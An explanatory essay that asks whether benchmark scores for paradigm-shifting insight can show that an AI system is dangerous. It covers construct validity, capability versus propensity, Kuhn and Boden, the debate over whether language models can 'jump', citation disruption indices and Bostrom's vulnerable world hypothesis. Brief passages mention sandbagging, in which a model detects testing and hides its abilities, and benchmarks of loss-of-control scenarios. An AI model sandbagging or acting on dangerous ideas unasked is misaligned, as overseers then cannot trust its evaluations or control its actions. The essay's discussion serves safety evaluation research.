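# Can a test of paradigm-shifting insight show that an AI system is dangerous?

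## The claim that an insight score can warn of danger

A paradigm-shifting insight is an idea that replaces the framework researchers in a field use to pose their questions, whereas ordinary research answers questions within that framework. Einstein's theory of relativity is the usual example. Several researchers have proposed or built tests of whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can produce such ideas. An insight score is any number meant to measure this ability. Most of the people behind these tests make no claim about safety. Other people argue that a high insight score should serve as a warning, because a system able to overturn a science might also make possible some severe harm that was out of reach before.

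Suppose a laboratory's new model scores 18 out of 100 on a test of paradigm-shifting insight, up from 9 for its previous model. A commentator calls the doubling a sign of danger and asks the laboratory not to release the model. The laboratory replies that the model is safe because 18 is a low score. Neither has explained how the score relates to harm.

Versions of the commentator's argument have been published. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose asking an AI system to rediscover a historical breakthrough from the knowledge that preceded it. They want such benchmarks to help "detect, evaluate, and regulate" superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence that exceeds human intelligence in every domain. They worry about concentrated power, inequality and geopolitical instability, but do not claim that a system that passed would cause these harms. *The Singularity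 Gate*, an unsigned and partly unfinished manuscript about predicting new scientific findings, treats success as necessary but not sufficient for autonomous discovery, and does not claim that it would show danger.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary on whether language models can make discoveries, draws a looser link between insight and danger, in a single parenthesis that raises the question of regulation because some discoveries "can be dangerous". *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* announces a public tracker that takes the same kind of inference much further, using scores that don't measure insight. Its makers treat benchmark results on abilities such as situational awareness and self-proliferation as progress along four scenarios in which humans lose control of AI.

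No published test named "transcendent insight" seems to exist in the research literature or on forums. The closest examples are informal. *The Idea of Paradigm Testing of LLMs*, a forum post, sketches exercises for exposing hidden assumptions in a model's reasoning. It describes them as "educational, not validated", and they are not meant to produce numbers. *Why Normal Metric Judgment Cannot Determine the Value of THEOS*, a self-published page, includes an "Insight Detection" rubric with an item named "Revelation", which covers whether the reader understood something genuinely new. The same page reports that the THEOS system scored lower than ordinary single-pass answering on a standard rubric, 9.77 against 14.03, and presents this as evidence that the system is too novel for standard tests. A score interpreted this way carries no information, because even a bad result counts in the system's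 favour.

### What goes into the number

The model in the invented case is a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and how its makers choose the tasks affects what a score means. The University of Sydney (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 graduate-level questions to which nearly 1,000 experts contributed. The organisers first tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. Early scores on such a benchmark are low because of this selection. If the breakthrough test in the invented case was made the same way, the older model's score of 9 is partly a result of the selection, and doubling it is less impressive than it sounds.

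A model's training cutoff is the publication date of the latest material in its training data. Insight tests depend on this date because a model trained on text about a discovery may simply reproduce it. The date is hard to establish. According to *The Singularity Gate*, laboratories state their cutoffs to the nearest month at best, and late rounds of training can add material newer than the announced date.

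The harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test, can change what the test measures. For instance, a model asked to predict a recent finding could look it up if web search were switched on. Elicitation is the wider effort to draw out a system's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or more computation. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, argues that every score should appear with its cost because developers can raise accuracy by spending more on computation. If the laboratory tested its old model with a bare prompt and its new one with a good harness and a week of computing time, part of the nine-point gain would come from the testing effort, and readers could not tell how much from the headline figure alone.

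### Capability, propensity and risk

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from the philosophical literature, in which a system has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". It distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully exercising it. A test records only performance. Repeated success under fair conditions is good evidence of competence, but failure may mean either that the system lacks the competence or that the testers did not manage to bring it out.

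*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) sorts safety assessments by whether they address capability or propensity (what a system tends to do), and by whether they examine a model's internal workings or its behaviour. Insight tests are behavioural capability assessments. They record what a model came up with when asked for a breakthrough, so they don't show what it would pursue unasked.

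More of a capability normally means more success at the tasks that need it, whereas with a propensity, success can peak somewhere in the middle. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option pays most on average, at $15. Reckless and overcautious systems both do badly here, and the probability of success is highest in a band of risk aversion between them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* also argues that capabilities and propensities drive risk jointly. For example, a skilled communicator with little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion.

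The available evidence suggests that a capability score is a poor guide to a model's restraint. *PropensityBench* (2025) placed models in simulated situations where they could turn to harmful tools, and compared their restraint with their general quality. The correlation was about 0.10, so differences in general quality account for roughly 1% of the variation in restraint (0.10 squared). General quality is broader than insight, and the correlation for insight could be different, but nobody can assume it is strong.

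Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. It depends on the model's capability and propensity, and on facts outside the model, such as who has access and what safeguards are in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a successful demonstration does not show when a system will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment would allow the consequences to follow. In cases of misuse, the human user supplies the intention, and the model's propensity matters mainly through what it refuses to do. The invented laboratory's model would have an insight score of 18 whether the laboratory kept it on an isolated computer or connected it to an automated chemistry facility.

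### Four steps from a score to a decision

The commentator's argument, written out in full, has four steps:

1. The score reflects a stable ability of the model.
2. That ability is paradigm-shifting insight.
3. The insight makes feasible some severe harm that was previously out of reach or much harder.
4. A particular score marks the point at which a developer or regulator should act.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold, so each needs evidence of its own.

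If a score measures a stable ability, it should be similar whoever does the marking. In *The Singularity Gate*, three AI models judged the same answers from the same system and gave overall marks of 15.15, 20.35 and 23.84. The strictest and most lenient judges differed by 8.69 points, almost as much as the rise from 9 to 18 that alarmed the commentator. If a laboratory changed judges between its two models, that change alone could account for most of such a rise. To rule this out, the laboratory would have to test both models in the same harness with the same judges, and repeat the runs.

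Even a perfectly repeatable score may measure something other than insight. *GIANTS* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model reads two scientific papers and tries to state the core idea of a later paper that built on them. The score depends on how similar the model's statement is to the real one. The researchers trained their own model, GIANTS-4B, to maximise that similarity, and it beat the proprietary model gemini-3-pro by 35 per cent. GIANTS-4B may have become better at anticipating scientific ideas, learned what kind of statement tends to score well, or both, and the score alone cannot show which. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended attribute.

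The general worry about AI and science gives some support to the idea that insight can lead to harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that advances in AI's scientific capabilities have heightened concern about biological weapons. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. But helping a novice mostly means explaining what specialists already know, so a model could be very good at it and still score zero on a test of paradigm-shifting insight.

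Evidence for this step would have to come from the harmful task itself or a safe stand-in for it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the human uplift study as the gold standard for measuring how useful a model is as a science assistant. In such a study, one group works with a language model, while a control group does the same task in the same time with only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, and a discovery test score, however high, can't substitute for that comparison.

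Choosing the score at which to act is a further problem. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which stronger safeguards or a halt become mandatory, and a cut score is the test result taken to show that a system has reached that level. Someone would have to justify a cut score of 18 rather than 12 or 40. Developers have struggled to justify such choices even for tests they designed with danger in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found substantive testing for large-scale dangers at only three of seven companies, and one reviewer complained that the reasoning linking an evaluation to the risk "is usually absent". That link is harder to establish for an insight test, because its makers mostly were not thinking about harm when they wrote the questions.

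### Four claims people make with one number

Much of the confusion about the invented case comes from conflating claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that the new model has more insight than the old one. This can be true even if both models are bad at science and neither is dangerous. Establishing it still requires testing both models under the same conditions, including the same judge. In *The Singularity Gate* results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked first of five models under one judge, which was also an OpenAI model, and last under the other two.

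Saying that a model has reached the level of human genius is a much stronger claim, and it needs human results for comparison. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, a forum post, argues that a well-designed intelligence benchmark would be impossible to max out without problem-solving ability above the genius level. But it also warns that published figures for "human performance" depend heavily on which humans took the test, and that benchmark makers can raise the bar by recruiting above-average people. The comparison itself may not make sense. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against placing minds and machines on a single line. They expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within one domain. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems answer expert-level questions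 in mathematics and science but still struggle to count the objects in an image. When a human physicist has a revolutionary idea, others can assume a good deal about what else that person can do, but the same assumption may not hold for a model.

The claim that a high score means danger requires all four steps of the inference and does not follow from the claim about genius. A system might equal Einstein in theoretical physics and be of little use to anyone planning an attack. It is just as possible for a system to be useful to an attacker without matching Einstein in physics.

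The laboratory's reply, that a low score means safety, has respectable precedents in other areas of testing. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, as saying that companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety. The argument is sound when the test covers something that a dangerous act requires. Paradigm-shifting insight is a poor candidate because plenty of harm requires no new idea.

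A low score might also understate what the model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, concluded that current tests in general cannot rule out a given harmful capability. One reason is sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and hides what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluations that withstand sandbagging among the priorities for research. But gaps in testing create uncertainty, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, and do not prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

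Benrimoh and colleagues concede that their own test has a similar limit. A system limited to the pre-1905 record has far less data than a modern one, so it might fail to discover relativity but still produce breakthroughs if given all the data available today.

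## What counts as a paradigm-shifting insight

Whether a score of 18 measures paradigm-shifting insight depends on which ideas qualify. The term goes back to the historian Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" for the theories, methods and model solutions that researchers in a field share and use to choose problems and judge answers. He used "normal science" for ordinary research within a paradigm, such as working out a planet's orbit from Newton's laws. When results don't fit the paradigm, researchers usually set these anomalies aside or patch the theory. If serious anomalies accumulate, the field may fall into crisis, and a revolution occurs when a rival paradigm replaces the old one.

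Kuhn held that rival paradigms are "incommensurable", meaning that there is no neutral measure for ranking them. One reason is that the same words mean different things in each. Newton's physics conserves mass, whereas in Einstein's physics mass and energy can turn into each other, so the two theories disagree about what "mass" refers to. Another reason is that supporters of rival paradigms disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Newton's early critics wanted a mechanism for gravity, and his followers eventually stopped asking for one.

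Critics accused Kuhn of making science irrational. He replied in a later essay, "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", that scientists do share standards, but they interpret and weigh them differently. He named five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy explained more simply why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but it clashed with the physics of the time and predicted the planets' positions only about as well as the Earth-centred system did. An astronomer of the day could therefore apply all five standards honestly and still reject it.

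This makes new ideas difficult to score. If a panel of leading astronomers in 1550 had scored Copernicus's proposal on a rubric that included "consistent with established physics", they would have marked it down, and by their own standards they would have been right. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes a similar bias in modern peer review, where reviewers trained in an old formalism judge proposals for a new one. An AI judge that learned from today's literature may well have the same bias.

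A low mark from such a judge still isn't evidence that an idea is revolutionary, because most ideas that experts call wrong are wrong. Judges can avoid the problem by marking only rediscoveries of past breakthroughs, whose frameworks they already know and accept, but then they reward agreement with a known answer. Mathematics is partly exempt because a computer can check a formal proof regardless of what experts think of it, although it can't check whether the theorem matters.

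### Three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity, a classification that depends less on how a community reacts to an idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a good analogy does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, which Boden called a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. One of her examples of transformational creativity is the chemist August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists had been thinking of such molecules as open chains.

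Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Most insight tests so far can only measure the first kind. For example, if a model worked out relativity without having read about it, the idea would be new to the model but not new in history, because Einstein published it more than a century ago.

Transformational creativity is the closest of the three to a paradigm shift, but to apply the label, someone must write down the rules of the old space, which is easy for chess but hard for physics. General relativity changed the rules, since it turned gravity from a force into the curvature of space and time. But it also combined a physical principle with a theory of curved surfaces that mathematicians had developed decades earlier. Two competent judges could therefore classify the same discovery differently, and one could give a model a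 high score for transformation while the other considered it a clever recombiner.

### Creative and disruptive insights

Benrimoh and colleagues wrote their definition with machines in mind. For an idea to count as a "creative and disruptive insight", everything humanity wrote before it must contain no appreciable trace of its concepts, and what was written afterwards must show that those concepts led to significant changes in human affairs. The insight may come from a group and may take years, so quantum mechanics qualifies along with relativity and calculus. Benrimoh and colleagues exclude discoveries made by chance, such as penicillin, and by exhaustive search, for which they cite the periodic table.

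Penicillin and the periodic table are questionable examples. Benrimoh and colleagues allow an insight to begin with a chance event, provided chance is only the starting point. Penicillin arguably meets that condition, because Alexander Fleming had to recognise that a stray mould was killing his bacteria. The periodic table is also an odd example of exhaustive search. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table and predicted the properties of undiscovered elements, rather than trying every arrangement of the elements.

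The exclusion of exhaustive search is even harder to apply to a machine. Suppose a system generates ten million candidate hypotheses, a second program discards nearly all of them, and one that remains turns out to be a breakthrough. The system has searched far more widely than any person could, but the search was not exhaustive, because ten million is a negligible fraction of the hypotheses that someone could write down. Something must have steered the system towards good hypotheses, and the exclusion leaves open whether that steering counts as insight, which it was supposed to settle.

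When the possible answers can be counted, a tester can at least calculate the chance of guessing correctly. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) does this for a set of mathematical puzzles. A random guess at the hardest puzzle has about a 6 in 10 billion chance of being right, so guessing at random would take about 1.6 billion attempts on average. A system that solves it in a handful of attempts has not done so by blind search. No one can do this calculation for physical theories, because no one knows how to list all the possible ones.

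The exclusion also concerns how a system reached an idea, whereas most tests grade only the idea. To apply the exclusion, a tester would have to inspect the full record of the system's attempts. The exclusion matters much less to someone worried about harm, since a dangerous compound is equally dangerous whether a machine found it by insight or by trying a billion molecules.

### The argument that language models can't jump

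Some researchers doubt that a language model could have such an insight. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity from what Einstein knew. "Jump" was Einstein's word for the step from experience to the axioms of a theory. Zahavy borrows a classification of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans. Deduction starts from a rule (all the beans in this bag are white) and a case (these beans came from the bag), and concludes that these beans are white. Induction infers the rule from cases and results. Abduction starts from the rule and a surprising result (some white beans on the table), and guesses that the beans came from the bag. Zahavy extends abduction to include inventing a new rule.

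His first premise is that induction could not have produced general relativity. Machine learning adjusts a model to reduce its prediction errors, and Newton's theory of gravity had almost none. Experiments had shown that inertial mass (resistance to being pushed) equals gravitational mass to about one part in a billion. The known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. A system that learned only by reducing errors might have proposed Vulcan as well, since it would have had little reason to develop a new theory of space and time.

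His second premise is that deduction could not have produced general relativity either, because deduction needs axioms and Einstein still had to find them. But Zahavy thinks a modern language model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the theory. It might even have avoided the mistake of 1913, when Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but dropped them, wrongly thinking the equations did not reduce to Newton's law in the ordinary case. The error delayed Einstein by two years.

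Only abduction is left, and the third premise describes how Einstein did it. He imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. Dropped objects would seem to fall just as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing. This equivalence principle is one of the foundations of general relativity. Zahavy calls the process "manipulative abduction" and holds that it relied on remembered bodily sensation. The fourth premise is that language models have no bodies or senses to ground their symbols in, so he concludes that they are "structurally incapable" of the jump. He proposes, for the physical sciences only, training AI on simulated worlds in which it can act.

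The argument works only if abduction is defined narrowly. Language models routinely make inferences like guessing which bag some beans came from, for example when they suggest a cause for a software fault. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts they can do this ordinary kind of abduction, in which the candidate explanations already exist. He denies only that they can invent a cause for which language has no template.

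The first premise also proves less than it seems to, because there was a signal that something was wrong, even though it was not a prediction error. Zahavy himself says that Einstein was driven by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, and the newer field theories of electromagnetism. He adds that an AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly have flagged this conflict.

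Most of the replies dispute the inference from "Einstein used his physical imagination" to "a body is required". *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory and treating gravity as the work of a massless particle. This shows that the theory doesn't depend logically on anyone imagining a lift. But Feynman already knew the result he was aiming for, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1907, so his derivation is weak evidence that someone without Einstein's intuition would have found the theory first.

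Balani and Panda add the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 introduced the assumption that energy comes in units proportional to frequency. They argue that he did so because classical physics predicted infinite radiation from a hot object. Historians generally hold that Planck was responding to new infrared measurements, and that the infinity became a central worry only later. Kuhn, in a 1978 book on the episode, argued that Planck did not at first mean that energy itself was discontinuous. On any of these accounts, the idea came from equations and data without bodily simulation, so the example still counts against the claim that such an insight requires a body.

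Balani and Panda nevertheless agree with Zahavy that language models can't make the jump. In their view, a system will abandon a rule only if being wrong has some physical consequence for it, and being wrong has none for a model with fixed weights. They cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal problems got harder, while the spread of its answers hardly changed. These results are good evidence that the model did not register its own errors, but they don't show that only a physical consequence could make it do so.

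Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, gives an example from an actual language model. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 received a figure from a theory about the lasting traces of gravitational waves and an instruction to search the web for similar-looking images. It proposed that the mathematical structure at the centre of the figure was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies. Farmer calls this "identity abduction", which means recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. He also reports the case's weaknesses: a human supplied the search strategy, the initial checks took place in the same workflow as the proposal, and nobody has independently reproduced the result.

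One sound example would refute a claim that machines can never do something. This example may not be the right kind, because recognising that two existing structures match looks more like Boden's combinational creativity than like creating a new framework. But Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may itself have been an identity abduction, because it says that inertial and gravitational mass are one quantity.

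Shi and colleagues tried to settle part of the dispute by experiment. They gave fourteen models partial tables to complete and added rules that excluded the most natural completion. In the simplest puzzle, the natural answer is a hidden set with a single element. The rules allow at most three elements and require an operation that changes something in the set, reverses the change when applied a second time, and does not move the element linked to the known data. The only structure that satisfies them keeps that element fixed and swaps two new ones. On puzzles of this family, three commercial models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the rules and the correct unnatural answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Two other models, which answer without first writing out their reasoning, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers across the whole study.

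So some models can drop a default answer when told that it is forbidden. Nobody told Einstein that Newton's answer was forbidden or what form the replacement would take. Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and leave the harder steps to future work.

Other evidence supports Zahavy's general caution. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa and colleagues (2025), found that models trained on a task behaved as if they had learned task-specific shortcuts that failed to generalise. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models generally did worse on abductive problems than on deductive ones, but this doesn't show that they are structurally incapable of abduction. Given the replies, Zahavy's explanation of why the jump is hard is still good, but the argument that it requires a body is weak.

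### Measuring disruption from citations

If judges disagree about which ideas replaced a framework, the later literature might settle it. The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, tries to read replacement from citations. It rests on the thought that once a paper has displaced earlier work, later authors will cite it and stop citing what it was built on. For any given paper,

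D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

Here Ni is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nj is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and Nk is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, when every later paper counted cites both the paper and at least one of its references, to 1, when every one cites the paper and none of its references.

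A paper with Ni = 60, Nj = 20 and Nk = 20 has an index of (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40, which suggests that it is fairly disruptive. If one of its references described a popular laboratory method, Nk might instead be 300. The same 80 papers would cite it in the same way, but the index would fall to 40 / 380, or about 0.11. The author could have avoided most of that fall by leaving out that one routine reference.

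This sensitivity is central to a dispute about the index. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the disruptiveness of papers and patents had been declining for decades. Alexander Petersen and colleagues objected that reference lists have grown longer over the same period. Longer lists mean that more papers cite a given paper's predecessors, which lowers the index even if science is as disruptive as ever.

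Vincent Holst and colleagues raised a different problem in 2024. If a database has no references on record for a paper, Nj and Nk are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as long as it has at least one citation. They argued that such records, which are more common for older papers, account for much of the apparent decline. Park and colleagues disagree and maintain that the decline remains after they adjust for these records.

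Citation counts also understate the influence of the most successful ideas, because people stop citing a contribution once it becomes common knowledge. Few physicists who use calculus cite Newton, for example. The sociologist Robert Merton called this effect "obliteration by incorporation".

Li, Lin and Wu (2025) defend the index in *Innovation by Displacement*. They compared it with interviews of scientists and with landmark papers that *Nature* had selected for its 150th anniversary, and concluded that displacing dominant ideas marks breakthroughs better than novelty alone does. They measured novelty by "atypicality", which is high when a paper's reference list pairs journals that authors rarely cite together. Novelty and disruption were negatively related across 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024, and this held across fields, periods and team sizes.

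Li and colleagues explain the result with an imaginary device that combines a microwave oven and a television. It would be new, but it would replace neither of them, because a replacement has to do its predecessor's job better. Their example of the opposite is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which founded a new science. A measure of atypicality would rate the paper as conventional, because its seven references were all to standard works in mathematics and logic.

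Part of the negative relation may come from how the two measures are built. A paper that draws on several fields gives later papers more chances to cite one of its references alongside it, which moves those papers from Ni to Nj and lowers the index. Even so, the finding suggests that an insight test that rewards surprising combinations of distant fields may favor ideas that seldom displace earlier work. Such combinations come easily to a model trained on text from nearly every field.

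Li and colleagues also found that methods are disruptive more often than theories, which tend to be novel without displacing earlier work. The most developed numerical measure of displacement therefore favours laboratory techniques, which is a problem for anyone who has a theory like relativity in mind.

### Three hard cases

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its makers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Biologists had been asking for half a century how a protein's sequence determines its shape, and AlphaFold answered within that framework. It would be normal science of a very high order on Kuhn's account, and its predictions would probably be exploratory on Boden's. It has changed how biologists work, which meets half of Benrimoh and colleagues' definition, but the concept of a predictable protein shape is much older. The AlphaFold paper could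 still score highly on the disruption index if biologists cite it and no longer cite the older methods. It is also unclear whose insight it was, since people designed the program but the program predicted the structures.

A proof of an old conjecture by known methods may be correct, difficult and new to history while leaving every concept in the field as it was. Such a proof is not a paradigm shift under any of the definitions. Zahavy notes that AI systems have already produced verified solutions to open research questions. A test built from long-unsolved conjectures would measure something valuable, but a high score would not show that a system could replace a framework, however difficult the problems were.

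In the third case, experts ignore a correct idea. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1894 that the circulation of air around a wing explains lift. According to Mabrok, leading mathematical physicists at Cambridge dismissed the idea, partly because Lanchester lacked elite academic credentials and partly because they preferred exact solutions to practical approximations. German engineers developed a circulation theory that gave usable predictions, and the British eventually accepted it.

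By Benrimoh and colleagues' definition, Lanchester's idea was not a creative and disruptive insight in 1900 because it had not yet changed anything, though the same idea may have become one later. The disruption index has a similar problem with neglected work. If nobody cites a paper, Ni and Nj are both zero, so D is zero as long as other papers cite its references, whether the paper is valuable or worthless. Boden's scheme works best here because a judge could have asked in 1894 whether Lanchester had changed the rules, although the judges available then were the people who dismissed him.

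### What the term combines

The cases differ because "paradigm-shifting insight" combines novelty, correctness, conceptual change and later influence, and a test can examine some of these better than others. It can check correctness where a proof or experiment is available. Novelty is harder to establish for a language model than for a person because, as Mossel (2026) argues, nobody can verify that a finding is new if the model's training data are hidden and unsearchable. Judging conceptual change requires someone who understands both the old and the new framework, and few people do while the new one is still young.

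An idea's later influence can't be tested on the day a model produces it. It depends on what happens over the following years, including whether other people read the idea, have the instruments to check it and accept its author's credentials. Tests based on historical breakthroughs avoid this problem by using ideas whose influence is already on record. But all of those ideas succeeded, so they can't show how many equally bold proposals looked just as good at the time and came to nothing.

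An insight score can serve as a warning only if it arrives before the harm, but a definition that includes later influence can't be applied to a new idea until that influence has happened. A test maker could reasonably drop influence and score the other three properties. The test would then measure correct and novel conceptual change, and many high-scoring ideas would never overturn anything.

Without a definition, the word "transcendent" gives a judge no criteria beyond those for a paradigm shift, though it suggests a higher standard. Anyone who wants to report a score for transcendent insight would first have to describe one idea that deserves the label and another that changes a field's framework but doesn't deserve it.

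## When insight would make an AI system dangerous

Suppose that a test really did measure paradigm-shifting insight, and that a new model did very well on it. Whether anyone should be alarmed would still depend on how such insight could lead to harm. The strongest argument that it could has four premises:

1. Some ideas that nobody has had yet would make mass harm easy.
2. An AI system with great insight would find more of those ideas.
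3. The system, or somebody using it, would act on them.
4. Defences would not arrive in time.

### Ideas that would make mass harm easy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the first premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial ideas, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

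Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. In that world, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have removed such common materials from circulation.

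The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve problems that require them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

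The urn is only a metaphor, but a sceptic cannot rule out a black ball by pointing to thousands of years of invention without one, because survivors would see a clean record whether or not the urn held one. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. That is enough to take the first premise seriously, but not enough to put a probability on it.

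The example also shows that the danger of an idea depends little on its depth. Szilard's idea was the same in the real world and the imagined one, so a panel that scored it for insight in 1933 would have given it the same mark in both. The two worlds differed in how hard it was to build the bomb. Bostrom assesses this kind of vulnerability by weighing how destructive a technology is against how easy it is to use. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, but probably not if the same team could make a biological agent that killed billions.

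### Whether an insightful system would find them

The second premise is plausible if a system simply draws more balls. If one in a thousand framework-changing ideas were black, ten such ideas would have a 1 per cent chance of including a black one, and a thousand would have a 63 per cent chance. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the calculation holds only if researchers draw blindly.

Bostrom compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn, with each ball's colour standing for how harmful the discovery is. In a more realistic version, he suggests, the balls have textures that give clues to their colours, so people can avoid the most ominous ones. A system working on the shapes of galaxies is unlikely to come up with a weapon, and a developer could keep its model away from the riskiest subjects. But Bostrom also imagines elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling out one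 drags others along. Nuclear physics began as an attempt to understand matter, so avoiding weapons research in 1910 would not have kept anyone away from nuclear physics.

An idea about the physical world also remains a guess until someone tests it. If a system proposed a thousand bold theories and only one was right, an attacker would have to test them to find it. This is a serious obstacle in biology, where tests take laboratory work, but a much smaller one in software, where a computer can often show within minutes whether an idea works.

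Concern about AI-assisted invention predates today's insight tests. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, used the term "hazardous deliverables" for dangerous technologies that advanced AI might help people develop, but did not include them in its technical programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists such technologies among the factors that would worsen the risks from AI. One example is a weapon that undermines nuclear deterrence. Such a weapon would be dangerous even if only governments could build it.

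### Whether anyone would act on them

Bostrom argues that the third premise can hold even though most people don't want to cause mass death, because a large population can include a few who do. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation whatever the cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million. At a rate of one in a million, a group of 100 employees with access to a dangerous idea has about a 0.01 per cent chance of including such a person, while 100 million users of a public model would include about 100. The premise is therefore much stronger for a system that anyone can use than for one inside a laboratory with careful screening.

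Changing people's motives would help only modestly. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. Some technologies would require hundreds of attackers to devastate civilisation, but others would require only one, and halving a large group would still leave enough people to do it.

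Some disasters could happen without a malicious person. If a technology gave a decisive advantage to whichever country struck first, fear might lead a government to use it. Accidents are also possible. In 1954, an American nuclear test released the energy of 15 megatons of TNT instead of the expected 6 because scientists had misjudged part of the reaction. An AI system might also act on an idea without being asked, and insight tests do not measure that tendency.

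### Whether defences would arrive in time

An insightful system could find defences as well as weapons, so the fourth premise requires a reason to expect that the weapons would overcome the defences. Bostrom argues that protective technologies should ideally arrive before the destructive ones they guard against. He calls slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones "differential technological development". This policy can gain time, but it does not solve the problem if defence remains much harder than attack.

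*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that only a few developers with very large computing budgets will at first be able to train a model with a new dangerous capability, but that more actors will be able to do so as training becomes more efficient. The first developers could use the interval to prepare defences, provided that they notice the capability. The paper warns that developers may not immediately discover every dangerous capability their models have.

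How the interval compares with the time a defence takes matters more than its length. A company can distribute a software fix within days, although many users install it late. A new vaccine takes longer because it needs trials and factories. Even in software, finding flaws may be quicker than fixing them. In a US government competition, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes.

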